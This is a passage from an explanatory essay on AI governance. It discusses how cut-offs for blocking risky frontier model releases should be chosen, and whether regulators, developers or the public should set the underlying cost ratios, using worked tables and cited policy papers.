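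Some disagreements will remain after any exchange. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) questions whether objective probabilities exist for one-off future events such as a hypothetical war in 2060, and an AI catastrophe is at least as unusual. In that case, a group can look for a cut-off that works tolerably well whoever is right. With the public's cost ratio, a cut-off of −0.2 has a cost at most about 0.17 above that of the best choice, whether 1% or 10% of models are dangerous. A cut-off of 0.75, which is best if 1% are dangerous, would have an extra cost of 1.63 if 10% were.

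*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes robust decision making, a method planners use for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many possible futures and several measures of success. According to the review, the method is largely untested for frontier AI, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to such uncertain decisions.

### Who should choose?

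No calculation yields a threshold that suits everyone, so someone needs the authority to choose one. Koessler and colleagues would ideally give that authority to regulators, who have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm falls on outsiders. They add that regulators can consult the public first, as American nuclear regulators did, and can consider more than total harm. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools and hospitals.

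Newman and colleagues want a wider group, including government, academics and civil society organisations, to help set the thresholds rather than only check whether companies have kept to them. They don't count the AI industry's joint initiatives as independent, because leading developers provide nearly all of the initiatives' funding.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined 12 companies' frameworks in 2025 and found that none documented how the company had decided what risk to accept. Almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on that decision. A company may consult people without saying so, but then outsiders can't tell whose views it considered.

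The main argument for letting developers choose the threshold is that they know more about their models. They built them, see how customers use them, and can run tests that a regulator can't. Koessler and colleagues accept that a regulator would need a lot of effort and expertise just to check a company's risk estimates. A well-intentioned but badly informed regulator could block safe models and allow dangerous ones.

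To see how valuable this knowledge is, suppose the developer's private test has a separation of 3 and the regulator's has only 1.5. The table shows the loss to the public.

| Whose costs set the cut-off? | Separation of 1.5 | Separation of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The public's | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| The developer's | 4.22 | 1.12 |

The public does better with a regulator that has the cruder test (0.82) than with a developer that has the sharper one (1.12). But if the developer's cost ratio were just over 7 instead of 4, its sharper test would make it the better judge. Nobody knows the real ratios well enough to say which case applies, so the argument that the developer should decide because it knows more may still hold.

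Combining the developer's test with the public's costs gives by far the best result, 0.32. This suggests dividing the decision. Developers know a great deal about how well a test separates safe models from dangerous ones, which is a factual question. But engineers have no special authority on how many needless pauses are worth accepting to prevent one dangerous release, because that is a question of values. A public body could set the cost ratio, or a cap on misses, and independent testers could work out the cut-off from the developer's evidence.

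Regulators don't necessarily share the public's values either. For example, the usual threshold for approving drugs in the US seems too strict for most deadly diseases. An official may get more blame for one visible disaster than for delaying many useful products, and a politician may favour one company over another. Involving more people in the decision partly guards against both problems.

Ordinary people could take part without judging any technical evidence. A panel could ask them how many needless six-month delays they would accept to prevent one release that helped attackers kill a thousand people. If their answers differed, they could vote on the cut-off. Each person likes a cut-off less the further it is above or below their favourite, so the median favourite would win a majority against any other. However, a vote ignores how strongly people feel, and their agreement may be spurious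 if they have very different ideas of the danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that methods for involving the people affected remain limited or underused.

Dividing the decision gives a developer less reason to hand over unfavourable evidence, because it no longer controls the cut-off. None of the 12 companies had promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. The authorities could demand full access or penalise developers for submitting a bad model.

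*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) analyses how a regulator should set its standard when applicants decide whether to enter a trial. A strict standard discourages applicants who doubt their own product. Past a certain point, the makers of bad products don't apply, so tightening the standard further only keeps out good ones. A regulator could use this to benefit from a developer's private knowledge without having to trust what the developer says. But the method works only if the developer loses something when an application fails and can't release the model without applying. American developers can still skip the government's review, so a strict standard might lead them to do so.
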